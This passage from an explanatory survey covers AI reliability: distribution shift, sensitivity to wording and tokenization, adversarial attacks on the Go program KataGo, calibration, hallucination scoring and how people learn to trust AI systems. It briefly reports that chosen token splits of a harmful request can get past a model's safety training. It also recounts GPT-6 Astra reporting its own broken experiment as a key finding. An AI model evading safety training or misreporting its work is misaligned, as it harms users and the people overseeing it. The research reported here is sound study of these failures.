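| Accuracy on original data | Accuracy on new data | Points lost | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 | 1.9 |
| 97.7% | 93.3% | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 99.87% | 99.38% | 0.5 | 4.6 |

As models improve, they lose fewer points when inputs differ from the test, but anyone who plans around the original error rate will underestimate errors on those inputs by a growing factor. The numbers are only an illustration, because the slope of the line relating scores on the original test to scores on different inputs varies in real data.

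The trend also has exceptions. Miller and colleagues tested classifiers that look for tumours in patches of breast tissue on samples from a hospital that had supplied no training images. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread remained after the researchers averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs. Heavily varying the training images narrowed it but didn't remove it. A hospital buying one of these classifiers could therefore have inferred little from the 95% figure about how accurate it would be on its own samples.

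Taori and colleagues found that training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, though the gains were small. The best of the accurate models beat the trend by about 2 points, and one model trained on 300 million images fell slightly below it. OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, later did much better. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), the amount of data can't explain this, because training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but doesn't change effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy is above the trend. Data from a different source can raise effective robustness.

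### School mathematics with altered details

Language models' high scores may have come partly from familiarity with the test. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions than on the originals, but GPT-4o, one of the strongest at the time, scored about 95% on both.

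Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy far more than changing the numbers did, and every model lost more this way. One problem asks how many kiwis a boy picked over three days and mentions that five of them were a bit smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total. Across such problems, accuracy fell by about 66 percentage points for the small model Phi-3-mini, 32 for GPT-4o and 17.5 for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Some of these answers may reflect a reasonable guess that a detail in a school problem is there for a purpose, but the stronger models still lost less accuracy.

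### Ten versions of the same request

The best recent evidence on small changes of wording comes from *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 requests with requirements that software can check, such as writing a blog post of at least 400 words. GPT-5 fully satisfies 95.9% of the requests. In a pilot experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the researchers changed only the word limit and found that raising it from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many answers fail.

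For the main experiment, a language model wrote nine variants, or "cousin prompts", of each request. Three kept the meaning and changed the wording. Three added a harmless, unscored instruction, such as leaving one blank line between paragraphs. The other three changed the requirement or the task slightly, for example by asking for around 450 words. The measure reliable@10 is the share of the 541 requests for which a model gets the original and all nine variants right. Unlike in pass^k, the prompt changes between attempts.

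The oldest OpenAI model in this comparison and the most reliable of the 46 models tested scored as follows.

| What the model had to get right | GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The original request | 61.6% | 95.9% |
| The original and three rewordings | 48.4% | 90.4% |
| The original and three with an extra instruction | 41.0% | 86.5% |
| The original and three with a changed requirement or task | 37.8% | 88.7% |
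| All ten | 27.9% | 78.4% |

As with pass^k, having ten chances to fail lowers a model's score even if the variants are no harder. If GPT-5's failures were independent, it would have scored only 66%, so they evidently cluster in certain groups.

The relative fall is easier to interpret. A group counts only if the original succeeds, so GPT-5's fall of 18.3% means that it failed at least one variant of about 18% of the requests it handled in their original form. The figure was 54.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 61.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Rewording alone caused GPT-3.5 Turbo to fail on 21% of the requests it had originally handled, and GPT-5 on 6%.

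So sensitivity to wording has shrunk a good deal, but ordinary failures have apparently fallen further. Between the two OpenAI models, failures on the original requests fell ninefold, while the share of successes that turned into failures on at least one variant fell threefold. Two things may exaggerate that difference. Developers may have trained their models on the original requests, which have been public for years, and one faulty variant makes every model fail the whole group that contains it. The researchers' automatic checker caught over 99% of the errors they planted, but natural errors may be harder to spot. GPT-5's score shows that at most 21.6% of groups can contain a variant that is impossible to satisfy.

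The models also ranked differently on reliable@10 than on accuracy. Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th among 26 open models on the original requests and 7th on reliable@10. When Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on further variants of the same requests, its reliable@10 rose steadily, while training on general instructions lowered it slightly. This suggests that training on close variants of a request helps more than simply adding training data, though they drew their training variants from the same 541 requests as the test and removed only exact duplicates.

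Letting software choose among several answers also helped, as it had with Codex. With three answers per prompt, the small Qwen3-4B overtook the best open model in the study.

Each request in this study needs a single reply. When the Princeton group reworded instructions for agents, most leading models did slightly worse on τ-bench, and several did much worse on GAIA.

### Medical questions without the expected answer

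Changing the answer options can hurt performance more than changing the wording. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi and colleagues took multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician removed the questions for which this didn't work, leaving 68. A model that reaches the right diagnosis by reasoning should choose the new option, since that diagnosis is no longer listed.

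All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 lost about 9 percentage points and o3-mini 16, while Llama 3.3 70B lost 38. The first two are reasoning models, which fits the pattern in school mathematics. Ruling out every listed option is probably harder for people too, so part of the loss may reflect added difficulty. With only 68 questions, each question is worth about 1.5 percentage points. But a loss of 38 points suggests that Llama 3.3 had been picking many answers because they looked familiar, whereas patients don't arrive with a list of options.

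### The same text in different tokens

An even smaller change is to keep the text the same but split it differently into tokens, the pieces of text a language model processes. A program called a tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way. It might treat "time" as one token, though the vocabulary may also allow "t" followed by "ime". Models are trained almost entirely on the standard splits, so any other split is unlike most of their training data.

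Earlier work had found that models still performed well when English text was split into tokens in unusual ways. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested this in 27 languages on six tasks. When the splits were chosen at random, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 23.8% of its score, Qwen3-8B 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B 9.9%. Llama's score fell 41% when the text was split into single characters. Scores dropped less in English than in most other languages, and the drop tended to be larger in languages that the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. Most of the gap remained when the unusual version had nearly the same number of tokens as the standard one, so longer inputs can't be the main cause.

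Larger models lost relatively less. The comparison covers three sizes of one model family, Qwen3, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

| Model | School mathematics, score | Relative loss | Reading questions, score | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.3 | 21.1% | 47.6 | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9 | 19.9% | 58.1 | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.3 | 16.2% | 65.3 | 10.8% |

The mathematics results are more encouraging than the reading results. Mathematics scores with standard tokens barely changed with model size, but the loss from unusual tokens shrank by almost a quarter, so the largest model was more robust without being more accurate. On the reading questions, the loss was about 7 points at every size, and it shrank in relative terms only because the larger models started from higher scores.

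On two multiple-choice benchmarks, the 14-billion-parameter model had slightly smaller relative losses than the 8-billion one. The smallest model's results on these benchmarks are meaningless because it often failed to follow the instructions and appeared to do better with scrambled tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi see diminishing returns to size overall, although in mathematics the second increase in size helped more than the first. Model family mattered more than either increase in size. Llama-3.1-8B lost twice as much as Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size.

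The two researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on English science questions split into tokens in many different ways, and describe this as an effective remedy. Accuracy rose in all the languages. With the best recipe, the average went from 78.3% to 81.8% on standard tokens and from 71.8% to 74.8% on random ones. But the relative loss from standard to random tokens stayed at about 8.6%, so the model got better at the questions without becoming noticeably less sensitive to how they were split.

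Ordinary users never choose how a tokenizer cuts their text. The problem arises when developers replace a tokenizer after training, or when someone deliberately feeds a model unusual tokens. Geh and colleagues showed in 2025 that carefully chosen cuts of a harmful English request could get past a model's safety training. Random cuts do little damage in English, so tests that used them did not reveal what chosen cuts could do.

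### An opponent who looks for failures

The Go program KataGo, which plays far better than any human professional, is a clear example of this difference. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played a fixed version of KataGo repeatedly and learned from its own wins. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

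The attacker is weak enough at Go that amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo mainly by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a danger KataGo doesn't detect until it is too late to save the stones. One of the researchers, a good amateur, learned the method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developers had built the first by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. The researchers built the second by training attacker and defender against each other in repeated rounds, and the third by using a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers beat the three defended programs in 91%, 81% and 78% of games respectively, mostly with other versions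 of the same ring. Defences should be easy to build in Go, since the rules never change and a program can practise against itself without limit.

An average can't reveal this sort of weakness because it weights each input by how often it comes up. In symbols, if q(x) is the frequency of input x and s(x) is the chance of success on it, then

average accuracy = sum of q(x) · s(x), while an opponent's best attack leaves the smallest s(x).

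If a system always fails on inputs that make up a billionth of ordinary traffic, those failures lower its average by only a billionth. But an opponent who finds one of those inputs can make it fail every time. Many of KataGo's losing positions may never come up in games between normal players, in which case it could have a perfect average in such games and still lose from those positions. High accuracy guarantees a minimum level of consistency, as seen with pass^k, but not a minimum level of performance against an opponent.

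More random testing hardly helps, as the 15 puzzle showed, but an attacker doesn't search at random. The attacker learns from each attempt which changes bring the system closer to failing, and can reuse a successful attack until someone repairs the weakness. The only informative test is to have someone search as hard as a real attacker would, and even that search can miss weaknesses.

### From benchmarks to a research office

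Real work differs from a test in several ways at once. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judges the results by the standards it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an October round, the best two of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65% of the requirements. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Someone would have had to reject or revise every piece of work the models produced.

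Models did better on clearly defined jobs such as coding and data analysis than on jobs that required judgment. In a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

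Six models fell short of the employee standard in Hong's November trial, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A high average across benchmarks wasn't enough to predict acceptable work in this office.

These failures are harder to classify than a wrong answer to a reworded question. Epoch's tasks are different from most benchmark tasks, and less exact, so doing worse on them isn't brittleness in the strict sense. The standard is also demanding, because missed requirements add up like errors in a long task. If a task has 20 independent requirements and all must be met, raising the success rate on each from 90% to 99% would raise the share of finished tasks from 12% to 82%. Steady progress on individual requirements could therefore produce very little finished work for a long time and then a lot quickly.

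When Epoch's Anson Ho tried to automate his own job in an earlier trial, the AI failed every task. By October, Hong and colleagues had dropped one simple chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually completed it on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks once models can do them keeps the test useful, but later averages will then understate progress.

Ethan Mollick tried Fable 5.2 before its release and found it close to a human expert at most intellectual work on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he adds that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He writes that these gaps no longer come from simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. This is one experienced user's impression, but GPT-6 Astra's misread experiment is a good example of such a gap. The report on that experiment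 was probably fluent, and a reader would have had to check the set-up to see that its main finding was wrong.

### Which weaknesses shrink as models improve

Models become less sensitive to wording and irrelevant details as they get stronger. Several kinds of test support this, although the newest models tested date from 2025, and sensitivity may be falling more slowly than accuracy is rising. The evidence is weaker for unusual tokenization because it comes from three sizes of one small model family.

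When the mix of cases changes, a higher average helps only if accuracy on the weak groups has risen too. It rose for the satellite photographs, but a shop or hospital would have to measure accuracy on its own groups. Accuracy on unfamiliar content usually rises with accuracy on the original test, and more varied training data can raise it further. But the tissue classifiers show why a model should still be tried at the new site, and Epoch's trial shows that even the best current models can fall short there.

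Higher average skill hasn't been shown to make AI systems harder to attack. The Go program KataGo was already superhuman when attackers beat it, and later defences stopped particular attacks but not new ones. Those experiments ended in 2024 and cover only Go, so they don't prove that no defence can work. But a developer who claims that a stronger model is also harder to attack needs evidence from people who have tried to attack it.

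## Whether models signal their own mistakes

Better models will still fail on some unfamiliar inputs, long tasks and unlucky runs. These failures do much less harm if the system flags them, because a person can then check only the doubtful cases. Rabanser and colleagues describe a case in which the system gave no warning. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a reduced funeral fare up to 90 days after buying his ticket, so he bought one at full price. The airline refused the refund because its real policy ruled out claims after travel, and a tribunal ordered it to pay damages. If the chatbot had sent him to the airline's policy page instead of guessing, he would have lost only the few minutes it took to read it.

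### Answering only above a threshold

In selective answering, a system gives each case a confidence score, answers if the score is above a threshold, and otherwise declines or hands the case to a person. Coverage is the share of cases it answers. A higher threshold lowers coverage and, if the scores are informative, raises accuracy on the cases the system still answers.

Suppose two agents each get 950 of 1,000 cases right. Agent D reports 95% confidence on every case. It is perfectly calibrated, since it is right 95% of the time, but its scores don't show which 50 cases it got wrong. Agent E reports 60% confidence on 100 cases, of which 40 are wrong, and 98.9% on the other 900, of which 10 are wrong. It is also calibrated, and 40 of its 50 errors are among the 100 cases where it reported low confidence.

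| | Agent D | Agent E |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a person checks | 100, at random | the 100 with low confidence |
| Errors among them | about 5 | 40 |
| Errors left in the other 900 | about 45 | 10 |
| Accuracy on the other 900 | 95% | 98.9% |

Researchers measure this difference, called discrimination, as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Agent D scores 0.5, the same as random guessing, and agent E scores 0.87.

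If a check costs $5 and an uncaught error costs $100, checking all of D's work costs $5,000, and checking none of it also costs $5,000 in uncaught errors. With E, checking the 100 doubtful cases costs $500 and the ten remaining errors cost $1,000, a total of $1,500. A check is worthwhile when the chance of error times the cost of an error exceeds the cost of checking, which here means when confidence is below 95%. The calculation assumes that the person checking recognises every error, although people tend to pay less attention when errors are rare.

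Good ranking can make up for some bad calibration. If E reported 98% and 99.9% instead of 60% and 98.9%, the same 100 cases would still rank lowest, and a person could check the lowest tenth. But a rule to check every case below 95% would miss all 50 errors.

### Confidence scores from the Princeton agents

The Princeton group asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. The agent could see the full record of its work and was prompted to consider whether it had found clear information and whether anything had gone wrong. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success.

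Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. Princeton University's *Key Findings* page says that discrimination "stagnates", which understates the improvement on τ-bench.

The table shows four of the 15 agents on GAIA, using Princeton's published scores. The last column is the Brier score that each agent would get by always stating its average success rate, as agent D does. Higher is better in every column.

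| Accuracy | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79.2% (the most accurate) | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 68.5% | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 62.8% (GPT-5.5) | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 12.9% (the least accurate) | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.89 |

The most accurate agent's confidence barely distinguishes its successes from its failures, and Princeton's average over both benchmarks is even lower, at 0.54. The least accurate agent is very overconfident, but its confidence separates its successes from its failures better. Only two of the 15 agents, with accuracies of 68.5% and 62.8%, clearly beat a constant forecast of the agent's average success rate. For most of the others, a firm that knew this rate could predict success better from it than from the agent's stated confidence, but the firm would have to measure the rate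 first. Poorly calibrated confidence scores can still help the firm decide what to check.

Discrimination could get worse because agents improve. A crashed tool or a missing file is easy to flag. Once an agent can work around such problems, its remaining failures are more likely to be plausible answers from a search that went slightly wrong. The Princeton data aren't enough to confirm this, but calibration and discrimination were modestly worse on GAIA's harder questions.

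Besides asking the agent, researchers can get a confidence score by comparing its answers over several runs, though that would miss a mistake that an agent like A repeats every time.

### Larger models that avoided fewer questions

A 2024 study in *Nature*, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, suggested that progress in language models was making their mistakes harder to notice. Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues compared models of different sizes from three families, OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM, some with extra training to follow instructions and some without. The tasks covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information. The researchers sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant, and related the results to how hard people found each question.

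Larger models and those trained more heavily to follow instructions got more answers right. They also avoided fewer questions, so wrong answers made up a growing share of the questions they didn't get right. That share was above 60% for several of the models trained to follow instructions. The models did worse on questions that people found harder, but they made mistakes at every level of difficulty, even on easy questions. When people checked the replies, they accepted roughly 10% to 40% of the wrong answers as correct.

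The older models' avoidance was less useful than it sounds because it included off-topic replies, which early models often give when they haven't learned to answer questions at all. Such a reply warns the user that something is wrong, but it doesn't show that the model can identify questions it can't answer. The newest models in the study were versions of GPT-4, and the best-known comparisons were between models that differed in both size and training.

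Some later models don't follow this trend. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration generally improves with size. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which checks models' answers against facts in a database, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. Both have far more instruction training than the early models Zhou and colleagues tested, so such training doesn't necessarily make a model answer every question.

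### Why guessing pays

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. Researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace such answers to both main stages of training.

Some errors arise in pretraining because some facts follow no pattern. Nothing about a person predicts their birthday, so a model can learn it only by seeing it in the training data. The share of facts that appear exactly once in that data is a good estimate of how often new questions will concern facts that never appeared. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. Like much else in pretraining, this affects rare cases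 most, so models seldom get an often-mentioned birthday such as Einstein's wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. Under ordinary marking, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earn 0. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing always beats declining. Guessing 1,000 birthdays at random would earn about three points and produce about 997 false statements. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

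They propose that each test state a confidence target t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. For a model that is 60% likely to be right, the sums work out as follows.

| Target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary marking) | 0 | 0.6 | answer |
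| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | decline |

(The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the main benchmarks, because developers who compete on ordinary accuracy have little reason to care about a separate hallucination test. They also reprint an OpenAI result in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. This result is consistent with their account, but it doesn't show that the marking caused the decline in calibration.

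*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews two other explanations for hallucination. One is that people who rate answers during training prefer those that agree with them, which rewards agreement over accuracy. The other is a mathematical proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination isn't inevitable, since a program with a database and a calculator could answer what it can and say "I don't know" to everything else. The two positions are compatible, because such a program wouldn't make up answers but would still fail to give the right answer to most questions.

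### What a "hallucination rate" counts

The testing firm Artificial Analysis built *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that does penalise guessing. It asks hard factual questions that models must answer from memory. The original set had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A model gains a point for each right answer, loses one for each wrong answer, and gets nothing for declining, which corresponds to a target of 0.5. At launch, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The most accurate models did not have the best scores, because they guessed too often.

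The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy. It defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

This is nearly the same ratio that Zhou and colleagues used. It excludes correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that, of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, it got half wrong and declined or only partly answered the rest. It doesn't mean that half of all the model's answers are false.

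Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on this version before the November releases, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the best overall score. The approximate counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Per 1,000 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 680 | 585 |
| Wrong | 220 | 45 |
| Declined or partly right | 100 | 370 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
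| Overall score | 46 | 54 |

Fable gives 95 more right answers than Gemini and 175 more wrong ones. About 76% of the answers Fable gives are right, compared with 93% of Gemini's. Fable is more useful only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is nearer to Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Astra is second to Fable in accuracy on these questions and has a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort. Gemini 4 Argon is at the other end, with a rate of 4%.

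The rate can be misleading on its own. A model that gets 20% of all questions wrong has a rate of 33% if its accuracy is 40%, but 50% if its accuracy is 60%, so learning more facts can make it look worse. A program that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, in an earlier set of results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page.

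Other publishers also use the term for different measures. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first put its hallucination rate at 4.2% and later at 2%. Artificial Analysis put the same model's rate at 51%. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis used different tests, so the gap between their figures doesn't mean that either is wrong.

### Training models to decline

Leading models differ far more in how often they guess than in how much they know, which suggests that developers can change how often models guess. Changes between generations are better evidence of this. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) found that OpenAI had cut the guessing rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Declining questions at random would have lost right answers along with wrong ones, so the new model probably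 declined mostly where it would have been wrong, although new knowledge may have hidden some lost right answers.

Google's models changed even more. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was above 80%, more than three times Claude 4.5 Haiku's 28%. Less than a year later, Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11%. The questions changed between the two measurements, and neither company has shown how much of the improvement came from training models to decline. Still, rates this low in models that also answer most of the questions correctly are hard to reconcile with the idea that more capable models inevitably guess more.

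Incentives have started to change too. According to the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, its overall ranking of models, gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on these questions and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. The 5% is enough to discourage wild guesses. If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly, gets half of the others wrong and declines the rest, one more guess raises its index score only if the guess has at least a 77% chance of being right. This scoring is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, but it applies only to the factual questions in the index.

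### What declining costs

A model that often declines to answer can still give as many right answers as one that rarely declines. In *KGHaluBench*, the small models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of questions. Gemma was wrong on 58.7% and declined almost none, while Llama was wrong on 30% and declined the rest.

When a model declines half of all questions, some of those refusals probably replace correct answers, and the user has to look elsewhere each time. *KGHaluBench* therefore recommends that models say where to find reliable information when they decline. Declining also deprives users of guesses that are easy to test, such as a piece of code or a list of possible diagnoses for a doctor to rule out.

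A refusal can still contain mistakes. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about things that don't exist, such as invented medical terms, and the right response is to say that they don't exist. Its researchers read 64 replies in which models had declined to answer. In 23 of them, the model went on to make specific claims about related subjects. Eleven of those 23 replies contained false information, though software that counts refusals would have marked all 64 as safe.

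A model with access to a search engine can look up an answer when it recognises a gap in its knowledge, instead of sending the user away. This makes recognising gaps more useful, because a model that is confident of a wrong answer has no reason to search.

Agents also need to recognise faulty work, which is harder than recognising an unfamiliar fact. The mistake can be in any step of a long task, and the agent may already have charged a customer by the time it reports how confident it is. Low hallucination rates on factual questions don't show that a model can flag a wrong charge. The Princeton tests come closer to measuring that, but the newest models they tested date from spring 2026, before hallucination rates fell sharply in OpenAI's and Google's models. Repeating the tests on GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 would show whether models have become better at recognising their own failed work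 or only at declining questions.

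## How success in one task leads people to trust a system in another

When a system doesn't flag its own mistakes, its users have to decide which results to trust. They can't test it on everything, so they judge it by the results they have seen. They may then trust it with tasks it can't do because it did well on others, or check its work less carefully after a long run without errors. They may also give up on a useful system after one bad answer.

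### From a hard success to an easy failure

Suppose an AI system correctly explains an obscure tax rule to an accountant. The accountant thinks that a person who can explain the rule could easily add up a folder of receipts, so the accountant gives the system the receipts and doesn't check the total.

The accountant has seen the model succeed at a task, judged how hard that task would be for a person, and expected the model to do anything a person that capable could do. This reasoning usually works with people, because hardly anyone becomes a tax expert without first learning to add. But a model's skills depend on how often they came up in training and whether software could check the results, so it can have an advanced skill without a basic one. The accountant can be right that the model handled a difficult tax rule correctly and still be wrong to trust it with the receipts.

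Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit "human projection" and describe it with a formula:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ · difficulty for people + (1 − λ) · actual difficulty for AI.

Someone with λ = 0 knows exactly which tasks are hard for the AI, while someone with λ = 1 assumes they are the same tasks that are hard for people. The rest of the model comes from the theory of school tests, in which each person has a single level of ability, so solving a hard problem is strong evidence of high ability and failing an easy one is strong evidence of low ability. Anyone who applies this reasoning to a system with uneven skills will tend to trust it too much after it solves a problem that people find hard and too little after it fails one that they find easy.

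### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics results

In August 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux tested ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It solved 82% of them, while adults solved 67%. Its accuracy had no detectable relation to how hard the problems were for people, measured by the share of adults who got each one wrong.

The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. With each 10-percentage-point rise in the share of adults who failed a problem, the predicted chance of success fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants evidently knew that ChatGPT differs from people but allowed for only about half of the difference. They lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more when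 it solved a hard problem than an easy one.

A second experiment gave 117 participants a chance to learn from experience. People succeeded on 78% of one set of problems and 23% of a harder set, while the AI succeeded on 66% of each. Participants made 60 choices between a person and the AI, saw the result each time, and then decided who should do ten more problems of each type. The best policy was to give the easier problems to people and the harder ones to the AI.

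When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants gave it both sets. When the researchers removed these features and presented it as a "black box", 15% did, and the share who chose the best policy rose from 55% to 73%. Giving the AI both sets would produce about 13.2 right answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 for the best policy and 10.1 for using people throughout. That is only slightly worse than the best policy, which may be part of why so many participants hadn't noticed the difference after 60 rounds.

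### When a stronger model does worse in use

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows how inferring a model's ability in one task from its success in another can make a more capable model perform worse in use than a weaker one. In the paper's example, the weaker model can do only arithmetic, which it always gets right. The stronger model is just as good at arithmetic and can also do multivariable calculus, but it can't do the single-variable calculus that students learn first. Users soon discover the weaker model's limits and give it only arithmetic, while those who have seen the stronger model do multivariable calculus give it all three subjects. If the stronger model's questions are split equally among the subjects, it answers 67% of them correctly, while the weaker model answers 100% of the questions it is given correctly.

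On a benchmark, every model gets the same questions, so a model that can answer everything another can, and more, never scores lower. In use, the questions people ask depend on what they believe about each model. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes the related economic point that a system with high average performance can be hard to use productively if people can't tell where it is reliable.

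To measure these beliefs, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 responses about questions from 79 kinds of task. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs, people didn't revise it. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds. In one such pair, Llama-2 70B correctly tracked football players who swapped positions. People who saw this answer became more confident that the model would solve an almost identical problem, but it failed.

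The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict people's beliefs from these responses, and compared the predictions with the results of eight models. The score is higher when the predicted beliefs are that a model will succeed on questions it gets right and fail on those it gets wrong. Wrong answers count for more when users require more confidence before relying on a model.

| Confidence the user requires | GPT-4 | Alpaca 7B |
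|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at 50% and 90% but worst at 99%, where Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse where mistakes have serious consequences, because people become overconfident in them.

The difference at 99% is very small. The score there depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and BERT's predictions imply that people would give those questions about a 62% chance of success with GPT-4 and 61% with Alpaca. The score's rescaling also gives GPT-4 no credit for making fewer mistakes, though people could be slightly more misled by each of its errors and still come to less harm overall. The study shows that people fail to anticipate a strong model's errors, but it's weak evidence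 that the stronger model is worse to use.

### Tests from 2026

People's beliefs about an AI's ability at one task affect their beliefs about its ability at the next. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured the effect more precisely by giving 240 people three tasks with the same scripted AI assistant. The assistant was right 30% of the time about grammar, 60% about travel plans and 90% about pictures. Participants saw the correct answer after every round and then estimated the AI's chance of being right in the next round.

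People who finished one task with 10 points more confidence in the AI started the next with about 3 points more. Someone who ended the picture task at 90% would therefore start the grammar task about 18 points higher than someone who ended it at 30%. Within each task, people revised their beliefs in the right direction, but at about half the rate given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Ten rounds were often too few to correct a bad starting guess.

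Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust between unrelated tasks as irrational. That seems too strict for real systems, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Someone who knows nothing about a new task should probably give a system some credit for its record elsewhere. How much credit depends on how uneven the system's skills are, which a study with a scripted AI can't measure.

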